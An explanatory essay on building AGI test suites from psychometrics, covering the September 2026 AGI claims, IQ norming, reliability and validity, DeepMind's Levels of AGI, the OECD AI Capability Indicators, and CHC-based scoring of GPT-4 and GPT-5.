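# Building AGI test suites from human performance data and aptitude testing

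## What intelligence tests do, and why AI researchers borrow from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. An AGI test suite is a set of tests that measures how close a system is to AGI. One way to build such a suite is to give the system tasks that people have also done and compare the results. Psychologists have compared people with one another in much the same way for over a century, using IQ and aptitude tests, and some AI researchers have begun to adopt their methods.

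The lack of an agreed test for AGI became a practical matter in September 2026. On 3 September, the AI company OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that benchmark (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

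In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the release, Brockman recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing found "intelligent" too ill-defined to work with, so he proposed a test in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Brockman described AGI, by contrast, as "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't played out like that. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a forecast about opinion, which could be checked by polling people but not by testing the model.

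A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. OpenAI had reported 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. But nobody had said beforehand what combination of scores would amount to general intelligence, and Astra had no direct result on some of the proposed dimensions.

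It also took care to identify which system was being tested. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. Independent scrutiny was still to come when the AGI Society wrote. The society sensibly concludes that finding abilities across several systems does not show that any one system has them all.

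It concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The candidates it lists vary widely, and include Turing's imitation game, the "coffee test" named after Steve Wozniak, an employment test from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, and a list of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents some of the ten as things a well-educated adult can do: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. That seems fair for the video game, but very few well-educated adults could write the screenplay, so a machine might fail that task and still outdo nearly everyone at it. Without human scores on the same tasks, there is no way to tell how difficult they are for people.

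Some of the confusion comes from using one word for two quantities. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework bases its levels on the same distinction. If both quantities matter, no single task can settle whether a system is AGI, however hard the task is. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society (ACS) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Intelligence testers reached a similar view about people long ago, so they gave many small tests and put the results on a common scale.

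### How a human intelligence test works

Informal tests have gaps that formal tests need to fix. Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, ran his own trial on the weekend of Huang's post. He asked GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the task, but he had to sit with it for three hours. His observation is sound, but it comes from one observer and one task. The trial had no rule for how much help turns a pass into a fail and no record of how long a person would need, and it used a different model from the one in dispute.

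An intelligence test uses a variety of subtests because any single one can mislead. The current edition of the Stanford–Binet, one of the oldest intelligence tests still in use, covers knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing, working memory and fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), using both verbal and nonverbal subtests. Vocabulary is the best single predictor of performance on intelligence tests, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), a committee report for the US agency that decides disability claims. But an English vocabulary test is useless for people who don't speak English, and the US Army was already giving such soldiers nonverbal tests in the First World War.

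Everyone then takes the test under the same conditions: a quiet room, the same materials, and instructions that the examiner reads word for word. The Institute of Medicine explains that departing from these conditions causes errors. An examiner who adds a hint will overestimate the person's ability, and one who leaves out a prompt or an example will underestimate it.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to the room and the script is the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and supplies its memory, tools and instructions. The harness can change a score dramatically. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on this interactive puzzle benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. An examiner's hint is unlikely to change a person's score that much. It is debatable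 which harness is fair, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores owe much to heavy prompt optimisation.

The number of correct answers, or raw score, means little on its own. To interpret it, the publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, a group chosen to resemble the population the test is intended for. For intelligence tests, this often means matching the census on things like region, parental education, socioeconomic status and ethnic group. The sample's scores give a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean.

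Take a test on which the norming sample has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a person who scores 60. The conversion has two steps. The first expresses the score as a distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

z = (60 − 50) / 10 = 1

The second moves that distance onto the IQ scale, which by convention has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × 1 = 115

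An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a person with that score is at about the 84th percentile, meaning they outperform about 84 percent of the reference population, the group they are compared with.

The same raw score converts to a different IQ when the comparison group changes. If university graduates average 65 on the same test, again with a standard deviation of 10, a raw score of 60 gives z = −0.5 against them, which would convert to an IQ of about 93 and the 31st percentile. Scores also depend on when the test was normed. Average performance rose through most of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), so people who take an old test against its old norms usually average well above 100, and publishers have to norm their tests afresh. An IQ of 100 is therefore a position within a particular group at a particular date rather than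 a fixed quantity of ability, and a headline that gives an AI system an IQ of 115 is incomplete without the comparison group.

The scale also rests on little data at the top. Only about one person in 740 scores above 145, three standard deviations over the mean, so a norming sample of 2,000 would contain about three such people. That is enough for most testing of humans, but it is a thin basis for ranking machines that outscore everyone in the sample.

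### Standards, learning and error

IQ scores and percentiles are norm-referenced, meaning they compare a test-taker with other people. A criterion-referenced score compares the test-taker with a stated standard. The Institute of Medicine gives the driving test as an example. Candidates pass or fail without learning how they rank among the nation's drivers, and in principle all of them could pass.

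Claims about AGI mix these two kinds of comparison. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). This definition is norm-referenced in form, but it doesn't specify a norm group or the abilities being compared. Huang's billion-dollar company is a fairly clear criterion, though most people would fail it. A suite can use both kinds of score. It might report that a system solves nine in ten tasks of a stated difficulty and also that it outperforms 84 percent of adults on them. Either result can change without the other. If adults got better at the tasks, the system's percentile would drop, but it would still solve nine in ten.

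Psychologists also distinguish aptitude tests, which are meant to show how well someone can learn or reason about unfamiliar things, from achievement tests, which measure knowledge and skill already acquired, such as the content of a chemistry course. The Institute of Medicine, which uses the term "ability" rather than "aptitude", warns that the distinction is less clear than some suggest. Both kinds of test draw on learning. People learn vocabulary at home, from friends and at school, so a vocabulary test could be either kind, depending on the words in it.

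Tests often can't separate reasoning from recall, which is tolerable with people because nobody has read more than a small fraction of what there is to read. A language model has trained on a large part of the written internet, so it may simply recall the answer to a question that a person would have to reason through. How much this matters depends on how one defines intelligence. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. On his view, a high score on an achievement test is weak evidence of intelligence if the system needed the whole internet to get it, though that might not matter to an employer who wants the work done.

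A test also has to be reliable, meaning that its scores are stable and consistent. According to the Institute of Medicine, testers can check this by giving the same test twice, having two judges score the same answers, giving two versions of the test, or seeing whether items that should measure the same thing agree. The usual model treats each observed score as a true score plus some error. The reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. Testers use it to compute the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability. For an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, that is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. Even with this respectable reliability, the 95 percent range around a score of 115 runs from about 106 to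 124, or roughly the 65th to the 95th percentile. Tests of language models need the same reliability checks, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

Validity is harder to establish. The Institute of Medicine defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so the same test might be valid for choosing students and invalid for diagnosing brain injury. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, matters most here. Part of the evidence for it is that scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and much less with scores on tests of dissimilar ones. Other evidence comes from how test-takers reach their answers. If they can pass a reasoning test from memory, its scores may be perfectly reliable and still measure reasoning poorly.

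### Giving mental tests to machines

AI researchers met this problem long before language models. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", named after psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They wanted the field to build machines that perform well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill as well as IQ. Requiring all of the tests matters because a program can do well on some of them without being generally intelligent. In the same year Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program, written as a third-year undergraduate project, that scored near the human average on several published IQ tests. It checked number series for arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions, squares, cubes, Fibonacci sequences and a few hybrids, and for some word questions it used a look-up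 list of 25,143 words. People who do well on number series tend to do well on other mental tests too, so a tester can infer something about a person's general ability from the score. The same inference isn't justified for a program written to solve number series.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe went further and tried to measure intelligence without human tests. Their "anytime universal intelligence test" of 2010 puts an agent into interactive environments that a computer generates by rule, and scores how well it adapts. The AGI Society notes that the design accommodates agents of very different levels and speeds. Difficulty comes from the mathematical complexity of the environment, so the test needs no norming sample, and a person, an animal or a program could in principle take the same test. However, the score is far from anything people recognise as ability in daily life, and it doesn't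 show whether a system can do what people can do, which is what AGI means.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes to check for this with the kinds of test batteries that psychologists use on people, sorted by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a standard map of human mental abilities, and to report a score from 0 to 100 percent. It argues that these tests are more valid than broad, general tasks because psychologists have spent decades developing them to isolate individual abilities, whereas a system may get through a broad task by "compensatory strategies", using a strength in one ability to cover for a gap in another.

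I think that is a good reason to start from human tests, but not yet a reason to trust the scores. The Institute of Medicine warns that a test can give inaccurate scores for groups its norming sample left out, and no norming sample has included a machine. Researchers still have to show that an item measures the same thing in people and machines, a condition psychometricians call measurement invariance.

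Anyone building such a suite has to make several decisions, preferably before testing the model. They have to decide which levels the suite will report, what each level means, and which abilities to sample. They need tasks that require those abilities, and scoring rubrics that state what performance earns each level. They also have to choose people to do the same tasks, and give them fair conditions and a reason to try. Finally, they need a rule for turning the scores into a verdict, such as Marcus and Brundage's eight out of ten. Averaging the scores across all abilities is another option, but it would let a model make up for poor memory with brilliant mathematics. Requiring a minimum score on every ability would prevent this.

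## What a level of general intelligence means

One of the most cited sets of levels for AGI is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position*. They first posted it in November 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. They modeled it on the levels of driving automation, which give engineers and regulators a shared way to discuss cars that drive themselves only some of the time. They wanted a similar way to describe the path to AGI and not just its end.

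A level of general intelligence is based on what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, so the system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious. It covers cognitive tasks but not physical ones. A system can reach a level by doing the tasks in a test, even if nobody has deployed it.

### Performance crossed with generality

The framework has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Crossing the two gives this table, with some of the examples that Morris and colleagues chose:

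| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based language program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
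| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Not yet achieved |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few others. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version.

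The right-hand column records past judgments. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision kept "not yet achieved" in the four cells below without new testing. Morris and colleagues call the original placings approximate and say that unambiguous ones would need a standard benchmark, which they did not build. So when Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026, nobody could use this table to check the claim.

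The levels help locate some of the disagreement about what counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits many existing definitions. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Two people could therefore agree on all of a system's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

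A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2 was Expert in principle, because it made better images than most people can draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

### Which people the percentile counts

For every level above Emerging, Morris and colleagues take percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, since outperforming people who can't read English would show little about how well a system writes it. But "50th percentile" then means very different things on different tasks, because the comparison group changes with the skill.

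Suppose a share *s* of all adults has a skill, and everyone without the skill does worse than everyone with it. A system at the median of the skilled group outperforms all of the unskilled and half of the skilled, so among all adults its percentile is:

(1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

If 96 percent of adults can do the task, the median skilled adult is at the 52nd percentile of all adults. If only 2 percent can, as might be true of programming in a particular language, the median skilled adult is at the 99th percentile. Matching the median skilled adult counts as Competent in both cases.

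If the task list includes many specialised tasks, Competent AGI is a much higher bar than "as good as the average person". Nobody is a median lawyer, a median translator from Finnish and a median structural engineer all at once, yet the framework would place a system that was all three at Competent, the lowest of its four human-percentile and superhuman levels. If the list consisted of everyday tasks that nearly all adults can do, Competent would mean roughly "as good as the average person".

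A program's percentile also depends on the cutoff for having a skill. Someone who learned the rules of chess last week can play chess. If the skilled group includes such people, a mediocre program will reach the 90th percentile. If the group includes only tournament players, the same program may not reach the 50th.

The Emerging level has a different problem, because it compares the system with an unskilled human instead of using a percentile. An unskilled human translating Finnish gets nothing right, so if the definition is read literally, a program that also gets nothing right is "equal to" that person and qualifies as Emerging.

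Once the comparison group is chosen, the test conditions still have to be set. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Morris and colleagues raise one of these conditions, whether the people may use tools, including AI tools. For example, they would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. But if programmers in the comparison group may use AI assistants, an unchanged model's percentile will fall whenever the assistants improve. Finding suitable people and testing them fairly also takes a lot of work.

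### Where percentiles break down

Even with the right people, a percentile gives a test-taker's place in the order and not the distance to the next person. Imagine a proofreading test and a logic test, each marked out of 100. Skilled adults average 50 on both, and their scores follow a bell curve. On the proofreading test people are much alike, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On the logic test they differ widely, with a standard deviation of 15. The 99th percentile is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the score needed for Exceptional is:

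Proofreading: 50 + 2.33 × 2 ≈ 55

Logic: 50 + 2.33 × 15 ≈ 85

A model that starts at the median of both tests and gains five points on each will rise two levels in proofreading, from Competent to Exceptional, though few readers of the proofs would notice the difference. In logic it will reach only the 63rd percentile and stay at Competent. Measurement errors also change a model's percentile more when people's scores are close together. One point gained by luck lifts the model from the 50th percentile to the 69th in proofreading, but only to the 53rd in logic.

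On an easy task, even a perfect score can fall short of Competent. If 60 percent of skilled adults get full marks, a system that also gets full marks outperforms only the other 40 percent. Testers often count half of the ties, which would put the system at the 70th percentile, but that is still below Expert, and the system can't score any higher. If everyone gets full marks, a perfect system outperforms nobody, and a system that makes one mistake ranks below every person in the sample.

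A suite needs its easy tasks, because failures at things nearly everyone can do are some of the best evidence that a system is not general. For these tasks, reporting the error rate against a fixed standard, as in a driving test, makes more sense than reporting a percentile.

A Superhuman system has to outperform all humans, and no ordinary sample can show that. A system truly at the 99th percentile, which is rated only Exceptional, has a 99 percent chance of outscoring any one randomly chosen skilled adult. Its chance of outscoring everyone in a sample of 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With a sample of 300, the chance is still about 5 percent.

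Testers can instead look for champions, which works in chess and Go because those games have rankings and tournaments, but most skills have neither. Even when there is a champion, "outperforms" needs a definition. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016, though each lost one game of its match. Morris and colleagues place both systems at Exceptional but don't say whether a system that usually beats the best person has outperformed that person.

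Beyond that point every system gets the same rating. If one chess program beats every human and a newer program beats the older one in every game, both are Superhuman, and human percentiles can't measure the progress between them. Human percentiles also can't show how well a system does a task that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might, for example, communicate with animals by analysing their sounds and body language. They reason that such a system outperforms all humans by definition, since people can't do the task. That follows, but the system could still do the task badly.

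Percentiles are still useful in the middle of the scale, on tasks where skilled people differ a good deal, because they provide information that a raw score does not. A careful report would give the raw score and the spread of human scores next to the level, so that readers can see when a higher level reflects a gain of only five points.

### Levels described by what a system can do

The alternative is to describe each level in words and ask whether a system fits the description. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a set of such scales, the AI Capability Indicators, in June 2025. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI relies on an abstract account of human abilities that is difficult to measure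 in practice. The OECD's indicators instead cover nine abilities. Seven are vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) combined with critical thinking, and a joint scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The other two, handling objects and acting in physical surroundings, concern robots. Each ability has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to everything that people can do.

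On the OECD experts' language scale, a level 1 system matches keywords in a single language and has no knowledge of the world, like a basic web search. At level 2, it produces grammatical sentences and works with two modalities, such as text and speech, in the most widely used languages. At level 3, it reliably gets the meaning right and shows some logic and social reasoning. At level 4, it interprets context, draws on knowledge at the scale of the web, and handles languages with little training text. At level 5, it also captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically, learns any language from a small amount of data, and keeps learning throughout its lifetime.

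Knowing that a system is at level 3 tells a reader roughly what to expect from it, which "67th percentile" would not. However, each level combines several dimensions that can vary independently. The language scale has six: command of meaning and style, modality, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. A system could be at level 4 on number of languages and level 2 on learning, and the experts would have to choose a single level for it.

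The OECD's rule for assigning AI systems to levels is inconsistent. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to reliably have "most aspects" of a level, whereas the chapter on method requires "all aspects" up to that level. The experts placed large language models such as GPT-4o on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language, because the models reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn as they went. The models got a 3 because they had most of the other aspects, but would have got a 2 under the stricter rule.

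Some of the wording also describes how engineers build a system rather than what it can do. At level 2 on the language scale, updates "may involve major architectural changes", and at level 3 learning involves fine-tuning (further training on selected data). Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude such criteria, and they seem right to, because if two systems translate equally well, the way their makers update them shouldn't put them on different levels.

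The same level can mean different things on different scales. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators, while level 5 on the vision scale is ordinary human sight. The OECD acknowledges that its scales vary between average and expert human performance. It also notes that the experts expected hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent information, to be fixed at different levels on different scales. The fix is placed at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale.

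The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible mark of human-level general intelligence. Such a system would need the creativity of a world-class artist or inventor and the manual dexterity of a capable human. DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level requires only the performance of the median skilled adult on most tasks, and no physical ability. Both standards are meant to identify AGI, but a system could meet DeepMind's while falling far short of the OECD's.

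The OECD rated the state of the art in November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for the other five abilities. These ratings are now of little use for judging current systems, and they combine the results of different systems. The 3 for language was based on a language model, and the 3 for creativity on the game-playing program AlphaZero. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports that older rule-based software reached level 2 on problem solving, while language models were only at level 1. Every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, which was bound to place the state of the art near the middle.

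The ratings rest on expert judgement where no good tests existed, as was the case for much of social interaction and creativity. The OECD acknowledges this and released the indicators as a beta version. It planned a first update for early 2026 that would include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, but its summary page still presented the beta version in July 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* already uses the scales to estimate how close AI is to the abilities that each occupation requires. The date of the AI ratings behind that measure matters, because 2024 ratings could make the gap between AI and those requirements look far too wide.

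A suite could combine verbal levels with percentiles by describing what each level requires and reporting what share of skilled adults meet the description. That would show whether most people or almost nobody can reach "level 4". The descriptions would have to be precise enough for two judges to agree on, and phrases like "appropriately interprets context" are too vague for that.

### How broad is general?

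The other dimension, generality, has two columns in the DeepMind table. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the range, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory.

The choice of tasks and the pass mark affect each other. Suppose a model reaches the skilled median on 95 percent of text tasks and 60 percent of tasks involving images and sound. In a suite with 120 text tasks and 80 others, it passes 114 + 48 = 162 out of 200, or 81 percent. In a suite with 80 text tasks and 120 others, it passes 76 + 72 = 148, or 74 percent. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the same model is a Competent AGI on the first suite but not on the second. Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure for the pass mark,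 but they expect the right one to be very high and still below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

In its principles, "Levels of AGI" calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, key prerequisites for generality. It later leaves open whether metacognitive tasks must always be among those a system passes. If these abilities are prerequisites, the tasks should be compulsory, and a system that can't learn a new skill shouldn't qualify however many other tasks it passes.

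"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living" benchmark, with a procedure for creating and agreeing on new tasks. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, and a fixed list invites developers to train for it. Testers would keep adding tasks, and a system that still passed most of them could be treated as general for practical purposes, because any remaining failures would be too specialised to matter.

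It is easier to show that a system is not at a given level. Morris and colleagues say that testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But if the pass mark is below 100 percent, a handful of failures can't be enough, and someone has to say how many are. Testers can also bias the list by adding tasks because the latest model fails them, which lowers that model's pass rate without any change in the model. They would need to choose new tasks without looking at the model's results, or at least report the tasks it was known to fail separately. Since the list changes, a level would need a date, much as an IQ score needs the date of its norms.

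Two columns are also too few to show progress in breadth. A Go program and a self-driving car both count as narrow, although the car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and roadworks. A system could go from one task to fifty related tasks and stay in the same column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. They grade AI agents (systems that pursue goals with limited outside control) on four properties: generality, autonomy, goal complexity, and efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings). They combine these grades into profiles of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

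Separating goal complexity from generality is especially useful for a test suite. A chatbot might answer short questions in every field and still be unable to carry out a month-long project in any of them. The DeepMind table can record this only by counting long projects as additional tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goal complexity from a single goal that an agent can pursue directly, through goals that it must break into subgoals and then balance and put in order, to goals that it sets for itself. As a rough measure, they suggest comparing the length of the tasks an agent completes with the effort people need for similar ones.

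They also note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. A suite would therefore have to assign a level to each combination of model and harness.

A graded scale of generality still needs a list of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, adapted from the one for cars, runs from a system that can do "a single automated task" on its own, through "a range" and "the majority" of tasks, to one that can do all of them. A generality scale with the same steps would be finer than two columns, but deciding whether a system can do "the majority" of tasks would still require specifying which tasks count.

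## Which abilities a suite should cover

People can do too many tasks to list, but it may be possible to list the abilities they use to do them. A suite could then test each ability with a modest number of tasks. Psychologists have worked on such a list for more than a century, mostly by looking at which test scores correlate.

### From test scores to a map of abilities

Their main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the pattern in many scores by a smaller number of underlying abilities, or factors. A psychologist gives many people many different tests and computes the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Six tests might give these (invented) correlations:

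| | General facts | Mental rotation | Paper folding | Digit recall | Word recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General facts | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mental rotation | | | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Paper folding | | | | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Digit recall | | | | | 0.64 |

People who know many words also tend to know many facts, but they are only somewhat better than others at rotating shapes. The tests fall into three clusters of two, which a psychologist might name verbal knowledge, visual processing and short-term memory.

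The next step is to estimate how strongly each test depends on the ability behind its cluster. Psychologists call this the test's loading. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 on the same ability and nothing else in common, their correlation is the product of the loadings:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Tests from different clusters correlate only because the abilities behind them do. If *r* is the correlation between two abilities, then:

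0.8 × *r* × 0.8 = 0.32, so *r* = 0.5

Since the three abilities correlate, the psychologist can repeat the procedure on the abilities themselves. A single factor, called the general factor or g, would explain all three correlations if each ability had a loading of about 0.71 on it, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. In this example, g accounts for 32 percent of the variation in each test, the ability apart from g accounts for another 32 percent, and the remaining 36 percent is specific to the test or due to error.

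Real correlations are much less tidy. The psychologist has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them, and different methods can give different answers, which is partly why the field argued for so long. Charles Spearman proposed the general factor in 1904, after finding that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone argued for several separate abilities. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid reasoning from accumulated knowledge, and his student John Horn extended the list. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels.

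The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines these lines of work in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning, form the bottom level. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, are above them, and g is at the top. Horn never accepted that g was a real ability. By the 2000s publishers had revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests along CHC lines, according to *A Definition of AGI*. That shows how widely psychologists accept the theory, but it makes later confirmations weaker evidence for it, since tests designed around a set of factors will tend to produce those factors.

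The theory has critics. In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom object, among other things, that the general factor explains so much of people's scores that most broad abilities have little left to explain. If the three abilities in the example above correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.5, g would account for 51 percent of the variation in each test and the separate ability for only 13 percent. A psychologist who reported separate scores for ten abilities would then mostly be reporting g.

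For anyone testing machines, a bigger problem is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which people differ. If everyone gets the same score on a test, that score can't correlate with anything. Nearly every healthy adult can recognise a chair from an odd angle or recall what they did this morning, so factor analysis mostly misses these abilities, even though a machine might lack them entirely. It also can't find an ability that none of the tests measures.

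### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and 32 colleagues turned CHC theory into a plan for testing AI systems in *A Definition of AGI*. One of the 32 was Kevin McGrew, who had done much to combine Carroll's work with Cattell and Horn's. They chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 percent of the total, and divided each into parts worth between 1 and 6 percent. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

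| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition-level algebra problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a card-sorting rule from feedback, and notice when it changes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2% | 4% |
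| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a noisy recording | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Say which of two numbers is larger, as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
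| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The list departs from CHC theory in places. Hendrycks and colleagues merged several kinds of human speed into one ability, and left out touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not sensors or limbs. They also added tasks that human intelligence tests don't include, such as generating videos and speaking in a natural synthesised voice.

The pass marks come from many sources. To earn the point for physics, a system needs the top grade on two Advanced Placement exams, which American students take in secondary school. That grade is often at about the 80th percentile of students who sit the exam. For inductive reasoning, the testers use private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the missing piece of a pattern. A system earns no points below the 50th human percentile, half the points from the 50th, and all of them from the 90th.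 For transcribing clear speech, it must get fewer than 5.83 percent of the words wrong, a published figure for human performance.

Together, these marks set a higher standard than the "well-educated adult" in the definition. A system earns each of the ten points for speed by matching the average well-educated adult on one test. About half of such adults score below average on any given test, so a typical one would earn only about five points. Most fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil, have a similar standard. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. But they didn't give the whole battery to a sample of people, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would score.

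People grade the systems by hand. The definition is a list of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset, so that testers can use the best tests available. Passing a published benchmark is usually necessary for a point but not enough to earn it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals, and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. They don't report how closely independent graders agree. Letting graders use their judgment makes the definition harder to game than a fixed set of questions, but it also makes a difference of two or three points between models hard to interpret.

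A system can also score 0 on some abilities despite having some of the skills they cover. For visual reasoning, a system gets the 2 percent only if it is proficient at every skill on the list, including rotating shapes, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face. GPT-5 scored 0 there but may still have had some of these skills.

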